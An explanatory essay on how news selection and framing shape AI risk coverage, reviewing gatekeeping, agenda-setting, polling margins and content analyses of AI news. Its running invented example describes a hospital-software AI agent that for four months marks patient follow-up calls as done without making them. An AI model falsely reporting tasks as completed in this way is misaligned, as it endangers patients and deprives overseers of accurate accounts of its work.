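# Public opinion on AI risk and how media coverage selects AI stories

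## How news is selected and how opinion is measured

Public opinion on AI risk is what people believe about the harms that artificial intelligence may do, and how much those harms worry them. Pollsters measure it with surveys. Communication researchers study the news that informs it, mostly by content analysis, which means sorting a sample of texts into defined categories and counting them. Few people have watched a company test an AI model or read a technical report on one that misbehaved. Most of what they know about such events comes through newspapers, broadcasters and social media feeds, which carry only a small part of what happens. Researchers want to know which AI events reach the public and whether this selection changes what people think. Most of the theory they use predates chatbots by decades and grew out of research on wire copy, foreign crises and election campaigns.

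### Gatekeeping and news values

Gatekeeping is the process by which editors, reporters or ranking software decide which events reach an audience. The psychologist Kurt Lewin introduced the idea in 1947 to describe how food reaches the family table (Wallace, *Modelling Contemporary Gatekeeping*, 2017), and the journalism researcher David Manning White soon applied it to news. In White's study *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964), the wire editor of a Midwestern morning paper kept every agency dispatch he rejected during one week of February 1949 and wrote his reason on each at the end of the shift. The editor, whom White called "Mr. Gates", printed about a tenth of what came in. His reasons for rejecting dispatches included "He's too Red" and "Don't care for suicides".

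White concluded that the selection of news is highly subjective, but his own tally looks more mixed. Nearly half of some 1,300 reasons for rejecting stories were a lack of space, and this reason grew more common as the pages filled during the evening, so a story that was good at eight o'clock could be worthless at eleven. The study covered only one editor for one week, and editors are no longer the only gatekeepers. Wallace counts four types online: journalists, amateurs, professionals with an interest to promote, and algorithms such as the one that orders a Facebook feed.

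Researchers call the features that make editors judge an event worth reporting, such as conflict, novelty or a famous name, news values. The classic list comes from *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965), which compares the press to a listener scanning radio stations and proposes twelve factors that affect which events get noticed. An event is more likely to become news if it unfolds at the pace of the medium, is large enough, has one clear meaning, touches the audience's own culture or interests, fits what people expect yet is rare or surprising, continues a story already running, or balances the rest of the page. It is also more likely to become news if it involves elite nations or elite people, can be explained by the actions of individuals, or is negative.

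Pace is the least obvious of these factors and perhaps the most useful for understanding AI coverage. A murder begins and ends between two issues of a daily paper, while a dam takes years to build and gets covered when it is inaugurated. Galtung and Ruge thought this partly explained why the press favours bad news, since an aeroplane takes far longer to build than to crash. They also proposed that strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another, so an accident with nobody to blame has to be very bad to make the news. Their list later became famous, but the evidence for it was limited. They reasoned from the psychology of perception, had no observations of journalists at work, and tested only some of their hypotheses, using 1,262 cuttings about three foreign crises from four Norwegian newspapers.

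In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) updated their 2001 list of ten news values for the age of social media. They looked for the ten values in 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014, then proposed a revised list of fifteen.

Two invented stories show how the list works. In one, a famous AI company launches a new model with its chief executive on stage, demonstration videos and a boast about beating a rival. In the other, a supplier of hospital software finds during a routine audit that its AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, has spent four months marking follow-up calls to patients as done without making them. The supplier fixes the fault and describes it deep inside a technical report. Nobody yet knows whether any patients were harmed, so it is unclear whether the case is an AI incident (harm happened) or an AI hazard (harm plausibly could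 have happened).

| News value | Model launch | Quiet failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity: the outlet's own story, or the outlet has it first | Perhaps, with early access | Only if a reporter digs it out |
| Bad news: death, injury, defeat, loss | No | Yes, though without a known victim |
| Conflict: arguments, splits, fights | Yes, the rivalry | No |
| Surprise: contrast or the unusual | Partly | Yes |
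| Audio-visuals: striking pictures, video or graphics | Yes | No |
| Shareability: likely to spread on social media | Yes | No |
| Entertainment: soft or funny material | Yes, people play with the model | No |
| Drama: an unfolding rescue, siege or court case | No | No |
| Follow-up: a subject already in the news | Yes | No |
| Power elite: powerful people, institutions or corporations | Yes | Hardly |
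| Relevance: groups or nations the audience knows or finds influential | Yes | Partly |
| Magnitude: many people or large potential impact | Yes | Yes, if anyone works out the number |
| Celebrity: people already famous | Yes | No |
| Good news: breakthroughs, cures, wins | Yes | No |
| The news organisation's own agenda | Depends on the outlet | Depends on the outlet |

On a rough count, the launch clearly meets ten of the fifteen news values and the failure meets three. The values carry unequal weight, so this doesn't mean launches will always be chosen over failures. Harcup and O'Neill found bad news in 442 of their 711 stories, about 62%, and good news in only 137. The count also depends heavily on the invented details. If the failure story had a named patient who died, a family in court and a leaked email from the supplier, it would gain drama, conflict and probably exclusivity. It meets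 few of the values because the failure was slow and had no picture or identifiable victim, and its seriousness hardly affects the count.

Harcup and O'Neill examined only published stories, so their counts cannot show how many events with the same features editors rejected. Journalists may also have introduced some of those features when writing the stories. Galtung and Ruge expected that once an event is selected, each person who handles the story plays up whatever made it newsworthy. Readers also choose differently from editors. In a small sample, the 25 British stories shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014, Harcup and O'Neill found entertainment in 17 and the power elite in three.

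### Agenda-setting and framing

Agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important, rather than what they think about those issues. The founding study is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly chosen a candidate. They asked each voter to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they sorted the political content of nine news outlets that served the town (five newspapers, two news magazines and two television networks) by issue, separating prominent items from minor ones.

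They then compared how much the outlets emphasized each main issue with how often voters named it. A correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such relation. The correlation was 0.967 for prominent items and 0.979 for minor ones.

Those numbers are startling for social science, but there are reasons to discount them somewhat. The tables name only five issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and so few points can line up closely by chance. The figures also describe voters as a group, so they cannot show that the people who saw more coverage of an issue were the ones who worried about it. The match also varied widely by outlet, from 0.96 for prominent items in the New York Times to 0.30 for those in Newsweek.

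Even a perfect correlation would not show whether coverage shapes what voters care about. Editors may print what they think readers already care about, or editors and voters may both be reacting to the same war and riots. McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlations alone proved nothing, but they argued against both alternatives. Voters had almost no way to follow national politics except through the media, so they could hardly be reacting to events independently. Editors were also unlikely to have matched local taste, because earlier studies had found that journalists and audiences differ sharply over what is interesting. In addition, none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill.

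The reply about independent knowledge seems stronger for some issues than for others. Someone who has been robbed doesn't need a newspaper to start thinking about law and order, and the same is true of AI and jobs for a translator who loses clients to a chatbot. But almost nobody has first-hand knowledge of whether AI could escape human control. A decade after the Chapel Hill study, *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) described a research literature still divided over whether news coverage influenced public concerns or the reverse. Experiments are better suited to that question because they randomly assign people to see different coverage.

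Framing means presenting an event so that one aspect, cause or remedy stands out. Robert Entman (1993), excerpted in *Selection and Salience*, defines a frame as promoting a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. Agenda-setting occurs when more coverage of an issue makes it seem more salient, meaning more on people's minds compared with other issues (Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke, *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing*, 2016). Ten articles about the hospital failure might push AI up the list of public worries whatever their angle. But a reporter could present the failure as a software bug, which points towards a patch, as a supplier cutting corners, which points towards a lawsuit, or as an early sign that AI agents conceal their failures, which points towards a law. A researcher who counts articles will pick up agenda-setting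 but miss framing.

Public attention to an issue also fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, a problem alarms some experts but the public ignores it. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people gradually realise what a solution would cost and who benefits from the present arrangement. In the fourth, they grow discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer issue draws their attention. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, though any agencies and programmes founded during the alarm usually survive. Downs did not claim that every issue follows this path. He thought it most likely for problems that harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack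 lasting excitement. Peters and Hogwood (1985) point out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* that he worked from impressions of the environmental debate. They tested the idea on 2,071 changes to American federal agencies between 1933 and 1982 and found peaks in almost every policy area. In the areas where they could compare before and after, activity was about 66% higher, on average, after the peak decade than before it. This is evidence about governments more than about the public, but it suggests that a burst of concern can have effects that last after people stop talking about the issue.

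### Five things people may mean by AI risk

A person who tells a pollster that AI worries them may have any of several dangers in mind. One is job loss, where the technology works as intended and an employer needs fewer people. Another is misuse, where somebody uses a working system to commit fraud, fake a video or break into a network. A third is product failure, where a system causes harm nobody intended, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or an agent skips the calls it was meant to make. A fourth is loss of control, where an AI system pursues something its operators do not want and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A fifth is extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans.

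These categories overlap, which is partly why articles and polls mix them. Extinction could follow from a loss of control or from misuse, such as someone designing a pathogen with AI's help. An agent that ignores an instruction might be a trivial product failure or a small case of lost control, and experts may disagree about which. The distinctions still matter when interpreting evidence. A rise in general concern after a month of layoff stories is little evidence that people are more worried about extinction. Someone who agrees that AI could cause extinction may not think it likely or think about it often.

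### How to read a poll

A poll estimates the views of millions of people from the answers of perhaps a thousand, and the calculation assumes that those thousand were chosen at random. In a probability panel, the polling organisation draws addresses or telephone numbers at random, invites the people it reaches and surveys them repeatedly. In an opt-in panel, people volunteer, often through an advertisement and for a small reward. Opt-in polls are cheaper and faster, but volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways the pollster cannot see. People who answer online surveys for money also probably spend more time with computers, which may affect their answers about AI. Probability panels have a milder version of this problem because many of the people invited decline.

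Pollsters use weighting to correct for some differences between the sample and the population. If graduates make up 50% of the sample but 35% of the population, each graduate's answer counts for 0.7 of a response and each non-graduate's for 1.3. This corrects for traits that the pollster has measured and for opinions that go with those traits. It cannot correct for a sample whose graduates are keener on technology than graduates in general.

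The margin of error is the range around a poll figure that allows for chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. With 1,000 people and a share of 50%, the square root comes to 0.0158 and the margin to 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. If pollsters repeated the exercise many times, about 19 in 20 of the samples would land within 3 points of the true figure. The margin shrinks for lopsided answers (1.9 points at 10%), and halving it takes four times as many people.

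The difference between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone, because both contain chance error. For independent samples, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Two polls of 1,000 people, each with a margin of about 3.1 points, have a combined margin of √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points. So if 50% of people are worried about AI in one poll and 54% in the next, chance alone could account for the change, even though it exceeds the margin reported for each poll. A rise to 56% would be harder to attribute to chance. Several polls moving in the same direction can also be good evidence of a change, even when no single difference between them is.

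In practice these figures are a minimum. Weighting makes some answers count more than others, which reduces the effective sample size. If 1,000 weighted interviews carry as much information as 700 unweighted ones, the margin grows to 3.7 points for one poll and 5.2 for a change between two. The formula is not strictly justified for opt-in panels, because their samples are not chosen at random. The margins that some firms publish for these panels assume that weighting has removed the bias. No margin of error accounts for the bias from a leading question. Subgroups need particular care because their samples are smaller. With 250 people over 65 in each of two polls, their concern about AI would have to change by almost 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

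## What content analyses find in AI news

In 2018, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. They reported in *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, for things as varied as running shoes and sex robots. Industry supplied about a third of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as universities supplied and six times as many as government did. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

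The 60% figure describes what the stories were about. A story about a new product can still be critical, but Brennen and his colleagues thought most of these were not. Reporters seldom asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve. Other early studies had similar findings. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage evaluated AI largely positively and framed it in economic terms.

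*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Three trained graduate students coded whether each article focused more on AI's benefits or its costs. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The share dominated by benefits was 58% in the Journal, 38% in the Times and 29% in the Post. Grandiose predictions were rare, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common. Just over half of the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. Only five mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

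ChatGPT appeared five months after the last of these articles. In hindsight, readers of those three papers were probably more likely to expect too little from AI than too much.

### Coverage after ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before and after that date, using 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, and found that media attention rose tenfold. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, in *How the media is covering ChatGPT* (Columbia Journalism Review), found that online coverage took off only in January and February 2023, around the time BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to produce content, Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google announced a rival called Bard. Much of this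 early coverage was company news, and on American television the business channels gave ChatGPT more time than the cable news channels did, with CNBC giving it the most.

The share of articles containing danger-related language also rose, from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. Ryazanov and his co-authors measured this with software that labels each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it describes, and the "Warning" label became about three times as common. Since there were also ten times as many articles, the increase implies roughly twelve times as many that mention some danger. The true multiple could be smaller, because the researchers collected articles through Google searches, which may favour recent material. Not all the dangers were grave. One example of a Warning in the paper is a sentence about artists who object to AI-generated images.

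Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, studied British headlines from January to May 2023. They collected 671, and the monthly number rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. They then sorted the headlines into themes that they drew from the headlines themselves:

| Theme | Headlines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% |
| Explanation or product news | 173 | 26% |
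| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% |
| Negative capabilities | 77 | 11% |
| Unclassified | 32 | 5% |
| Journalist tries it out | 28 | 4% |
| Humour | 24 | 4% |

This is the best evidence that AI news was alarmist in that period, but "impending danger" is a broad category. It includes a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk as well as headlines about annihilation. Editors also write headlines to attract attention, and the article under a frightening headline may be quite measured.

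### Which harms the articles describe

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the most detailed count of AI harms in the news. It examines the types of risk reported by English-language outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Its final figures depend on a long series of filters applied to the articles.

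The researchers began with 40 search terms, such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". They took 31 from New York Times articles about AI and nine from articles in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They ran the terms through GDELT, a service that monitors online news around the world, and found 921,057 links for January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only the 178,172 links to sites on a list of recognised news outlets, which removed press-release services and aggregators. Their software could retrieve the text of only 31,252 of these articles (17.5%), because the rest were no longer online or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages.

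The later steps mostly used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It classified 20,935 articles as describing at least one effect of an AI system, good or bad. It then summarised each negative effect in a sentence, for a total of 36,793 effects from 12,385 articles, and assigned each one to one of the seven risk categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier classifications.

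The researchers checked the model against their own judgement at each stage. They report its accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On 300 articles that the researchers labelled by hand, the model scored 0.82 out of a possible 1 at spotting articles with an effect. Its summaries captured the reported harms in 48 of 50 articles. On 300 hand-labelled harms, it scored 0.90 at choosing the category, with a low of 0.76 for harms from the way people interact with AI. These scores are respectable, but the model may have been too strict when it first filtered for articles with an effect. The researchers found an effect in 77% of the articles they read themselves, while the model found one in 67% of the full set, and chance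 would seldom produce a ten-point gap with a sample of 300.

The table shows the percentage of harm-reporting articles that mention each type of risk. The "All six" column pools the article counts that Allaham and colleagues give for each country. One article can appear in several rows.

| Type of risk | All six | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
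| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36 | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33 | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 19 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 15 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
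| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| *Number of articles* | 12,385 | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

These percentages cover only the articles that report a harm, which make up about 40% of the 31,252 that the researchers retrieved. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appear in about 14% of all the articles retrieved, and system safety and failures in under 8%.

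The categories also don't follow the distinctions that matter most for public opinion. The first row covers job losses, concentrated power, weak regulation and data centres' electricity use. The fourth covers AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes, systems that are merely unreliable, and the question of whether AI systems deserve rights, so it can't be used to work out how often the press mentions extinction.

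In a companion paper, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) applied much the same method to 27 countries and developed their own categories from 16,312 articles that report harm. Societal risks were the most common, at 50.6%, followed by legal and rights-related risks, at 32.9%. Existential risks ranked fifth of six, ahead only of environmental risks.

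In the six-country paper, the differences between countries were statistically significant for every category except privacy and security. But the Jerusalem Post supplied 190 of the 266 Israeli articles, and the Daily Maverick 148 of the 206 South African ones, so the results for those two countries mostly describe one publication each. The American and British results are more reliable because they draw on 69 and 18 sites. The clearest contrast between those two countries is in misuse, which appears in 38% of British harm stories and 31% of American ones.

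The missing paywalled articles are harder to allow for. The sample includes some pieces from the New York Times and the Washington Post, and business titles such as Forbes, Fortune and CNBC are among its largest contributors, so it isn't limited to down-market outlets. But more than four in five eligible links yielded nothing, and subscription outlets may well cover AI differently.

### Left and right in the United States

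For the American articles, Allaham's team also classified each outlet's political leaning using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% of harm stories from right-wing outlets and 25% of those from left-wing outlets, and misuse appeared in 43% and 36%, respectively. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were more common in harm stories from left-wing outlets, at 37% compared with 26% for right-wing outlets.

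Right-wing outlets report more on AI discrimination than left-wing outlets do, but the two cover different kinds. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots favour the left, or that Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminate against applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Both groups of readers would learn that AI is biased, but they would get opposite ideas of whom it is biased against. Counting topics misses this difference in framing because it puts both kinds of story in the same category.

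Coverage of system safety was similarly split. Left-wing outlets tended to describe unreliable products with weak guardrails, while right-wing outlets gave more attention to dangerous capabilities, loss of control and extinction. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues also found that existential risk had its largest share, 9.1%, in right-leaning outlets.

However, about 430 of the roughly 460 "right-wing" articles came from five sites: Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and the Patriot Post. Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business counted as centre-right, and the centre-right group reported socioeconomic and environmental risks more often than any other, at 40%. So the pattern reflects a small set of partisan sites, not conservative-leaning media in general.

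British studies disagree about whether AI coverage varies with an outlet's political leaning. Brennen and his colleagues found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, bias and privacy. Five years later, Roe and Perkins found few differences. However, they studied only headlines from a short period and sorted them by theme and tone, so they may have missed cases where newspapers sounded equally alarmed about different things.

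### Caution in North America

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked what lesson a reader would take from an AI story. They gathered 12,924 English-language articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI. The other 4,000 came from the same search but were mainly about something else, and served as a comparison.

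Two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each article, stated its moral in one sentence, and reduced that sentence to one to three keywords. Piper and Pearman worded the instructions in eight different ways so that the results would not depend on any single phrasing. They counted a story as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words, such as "risk", "accountability", "privacy" and "trust". They used a separate list, with words like "progress", "efficiency" and "growth", to identify stories of innovation.

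Human readers judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant for 100 articles. Agreement between the two models on which keywords were most common was only weak to moderate. The word list is also crude, so a company's account of how it built a trustworthy product could count as cautionary because the moral mentions trust.

North American stories leaned towards caution. Their distinctive keywords included "skepticism", "exploitation" and "greed", while "collaboration" and "prosperity" were more typical of the other regions. North American stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. But North American articles were more negative in general. Among articles about AI, an estimated 33% had a negative tone in North America, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. Among the comparison articles, the estimates were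 41% in North America and 15% to 25% elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman compared articles of similar tone, the gap in caution shrank to 5.0 points. They conclude that the caution is largely due to a gloomy style of journalism and only partly due to AI.

That conclusion is plausible, but the adjustment may overcorrect. According to their appendix, Piper and Pearman asked the models whether a story represents *AI* positively or negatively, not whether the story is gloomy overall. A story that represents AI negatively will usually have a cautionary moral, so comparing only stories that represent AI equally favorably removes some of the difference the researchers set out to explain. The comparison articles are better evidence of general negativity, though the question is awkward for a story that barely concerns AI.

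North American coverage may also look more negative partly because the comparison is with official optimism elsewhere. The Chinese sample consists of the South China Morning Post and China Daily, a state newspaper. An earlier content analysis by Van Noort, reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that Chinese state-aligned media almost never framed AI as a risk. Hopes for development also contribute to the gap. A study by Mota, summarised by Freie Universität Berlin (2026), found that developing countries placed the greatest hopes in AI, particularly as a way to become less dependent on foreign technology. It also found that the rivalry between China and the United States was one of the main storylines in AI coverage worldwide.

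### Television, and coverage since 2024

Nearly all of this research concerns text, but *AI as news content on Spanish television channels* (Díaz Monsalvo and López Vidales, 2024) covers Spain's three most watched news channels and their websites from January 2023 to February 2024. It counts 798 items, 256 of which aired. The aired items averaged a minute and a half and totalled about six and a half hours across the three channels in 14 months, so a viewer who relied on the evening news would have seen rather little about AI.

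Across broadcasts and websites, 33% of the items were positive, 25% negative, 29% mixed and the rest neutral. Business leaders were the most common source (234 of 1,524), followed by engineers. About 10% of the sources were AI systems, since reporters liked to show what the software could produce. The negative items used words such as "deepfake", "nudity", "minors" and "victim". On this evidence, Spanish viewers heard about AI's dangers mainly through stories about sexual images and fakery.

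More recently, Carma, a company that sells media analysis, examined 12,000 articles published by 500 outlets worldwide between January and December 2025. According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, 57% of the coverage was positive, and chief executives were both the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. Commercial research deserves some caution, but the result fits the Spanish one and the older British one. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Framing Generative AI* that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal discussed the social and economic effects of generative AI more than its cultural or political ones.

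None of these studies covers 2026. The most detailed ones cover articles only up to the autumn of 2024, before AI agents were in wide use and before the agent misbehaviour that companies disclosed in 2026. The balance between good and bad news may have shifted since then.

### Promotional or alarmist?

Some people who follow AI news complain that it is too alarmist, while others complain that it is too deferential to the industry. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton called it "sensationalised crap", and many technologists privately grumble about killer-robot stories. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, describes an "AI panic" in which journalists play up the possibility of extinction and neglect present harms such as discrimination. Nielsen, by contrast, argues that the coverage mostly follows the industry's lead and often takes its claims at face value.

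Most AI news is not alarmist. Even in North America, the most negative region in Piper and Pearman's data, about two-thirds of AI articles were neutral or positive about the technology. Existential risk ranked near the bottom among reported harms. British headlines in the spring of 2023 were much more alarmist. Danger was their most common theme and appeared almost three times as often as positive capabilities.

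The charge that the news promotes AI has wider support, because studies from several countries and periods find heavy use of industry sources and more positive than negative stories. But a positive story isn't necessarily promotional, since a report that an AI system detects tumours well may be correct. These studies measure tone, topics and sources but don't check the articles' claims against what the systems could do, so they can't show that reporters exaggerated in either direction.

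Both complaints can be fair because they apply to different stories. In the North American articles, Piper and Pearman found the most negative treatment of AI in stories about politics, followed by media, entertainment and law. Stories about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were generally more positive. Readers of a newspaper's business pages and readers of its politics pages could reasonably disagree about whether the paper is too kind to AI.

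Coverage differs even more sharply depending on whom the articles cite. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether the people in each article had a stake in the AI product discussed, as its developers, its sellers or the academics who built it. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that cited only people with a stake, 46% of those that also cited other sources, and 12% of those that cited no one with a stake. Activists appeared in eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those eight stressed drawbacks.

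The sources do not necessarily cause the tone, since a story's subject may determine both. A reporter covering a new product naturally calls the company that made it, while one covering police surveillance calls a politician or a campaigner. Journalists also sometimes supplied criticism themselves, so costs still dominated in 21% of the articles that cited only people with a stake. The share was 38% in the New York Times and 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

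The same story can sometimes support both the complaint that AI coverage is alarmist and the complaint that it is industry-led. Roe and Perkins classified under impending danger an Independent headline about Elon Musk's plan to launch a chatbot called TruthGPT after warning of "annihilation". They did the same with a Telegraph headline about the head of OpenAI asking American senators for regulation amid a risk of catastrophe. Both stories are alarming in tone but industry-led in source and subject, and the first is a product announcement. Researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same headline depending on whether they count sources or frightening words.

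João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as open, and compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães and Smit think the argument over hype and alarm misses what the two kinds of story share. Magalhães argues that presenting AI's impact as unavoidable serves the interests of large technology companies, because it leaves little room for people who would rather refuse the technology. Their reading of the coverage seems right to me for both kinds of story, since predictions of a cure for cancer and of a catastrophe both assume that AI arrives. An analysis of articles alone can't test whether readers become more resigned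 as a result.

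## How newsrooms and AI companies influence the choice of stories

Counts of published articles show which AI stories reporters chose, but not why. Interviews and journalists' own accounts suggest that part of the reason is that companies make certain stories far easier to write than others, and few reporters have time to look for the rest.

### How a model launch becomes news

Several people who took part in OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 wrote about it. A couple of weeks before the launch, OpenAI invited five developers to its headquarters. One of them, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, signed a non-disclosure agreement and a video release, then was paid to spend a couple of hours trying the model while a professional crew filmed him.

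OpenAI briefed journalists before it launched GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, used the briefing to promote the model's "router", which decides how much computing effort each question gets. Such briefings usually come with an embargo, an agreement that gives reporters information early if they hold their stories until a set time. On launch day, OpenAI published a system card, a technical document that describes a model and its safety tests, and a blog post calling GPT-5 its "smartest, fastest, and most useful model yet". Everything PR News, a public relations trade site, describes system cards as the closest thing AI has to a press release, since they give reporters what they need without a phone call. A reporter could write a competent launch story from this material without speaking to anyone outside the company.

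The public mostly learns about embargoes when someone breaks one. In May 2025, Time published an article about Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus too early, apparently by accident, and quickly took it down. VentureBeat noticed and reported the slip before the official announcement. An embargo helps readers by giving reporters time to read the documents and call an outside expert instead of racing each other. But the company decides who gets that time and when every outlet publishes.

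The resulting stories look much alike, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic told the outlet that journalists converge on a story because everyone in their social media feeds seems to be discussing it. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, said the coverage lacks follow-up reporting on whether the product worked and whether people adopted it. Reporters have often moved on to the next release before those questions can be answered.

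Launch-day stories can miss how users react to a new model, as happened with GPT-5. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) reported that reviews were mixed within 24 hours, and the praise it quoted came from Willison, one of the five developers with early access. The technology newsletter Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that the worst day to review a model is the day it comes out. Users were soon furious that OpenAI had withdrawn older models they were attached to, and the company restored them.

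OpenAI then invited ten reporters to dinner with Altman. In Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, one of the guests calls this damage control but also a breath of fresh air, because technology companies usually let reporters speak to their chief executives only off the record. Reporters could quote Altman even on the launch's problems, and he said that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". Companies have often been less open. In 2019 the journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in idkcz's *The problems facing tech journalism* (2019), attacked briefings "on background", where reporters may use the information but not name the speaker. If the company later changes its position, the reporter looks foolish.

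### How a failure becomes news

The invented hospital supplier from earlier, whose AI agent marked patient calls as done without making them, would not hold a press briefing about the failure. Someone else would have to tell a reporter, perhaps an employee, a patient or a researcher who had read to the end of the technical report. The reporter would then need the agent's logs, which belong to the supplier. An outside expert could say whether the account sounded plausible but could not examine the system. After several weeks, the editor would have a story with an uncertain central claim and no picture, and a lawyer might want to read it before publication. Some of this sequence is inference, because journalists have described launches in much more detail than failures.

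Reporters have uncovered some stories about AI companies themselves. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an early 2025 essay by an employee of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that funds AI reporting, gives two examples. Vox revealed the restrictive non-disclosure agreements that OpenAI had departing staff sign, and the company promptly changed them. 404 Media found that an AI platform was generating images that could amount to child pornography, and a cloud provider dropped the platform. Reporters could obtain the contracts and images behind these stories, but there may be no comparable evidence outside a company when a model misbehaves inside its own systems.

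Companies also treat the two kinds of news differently in their non-disclosure agreements. Willison's agreement lasted until OpenAI wanted people to hear about GPT-5, but an agreement with a departing employee has no product launch to end it.

Safety news can still reach reporters the way product launches do. The Time article that appeared too early was mainly about the risks of Claude 4 Opus and Anthropic's precautions. When a company reports a danger itself, reporters get documents, access to experts and a publication date, as they would for a product. This probably favours coverage of risks that companies find in their own tests over failures that outsiders discover later. The company also controls the timing and may disclose a failure months after it happens.

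### Few specialists and little time

Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who also directed grants at Tarbell at the time, estimated in early 2025 that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. His figures, reported in a Tarbell essay, exclude the centre's own fellows. They are one informed person's guess and are probably too low for late 2026, since AI was already one of the few subjects newsrooms were hiring for.

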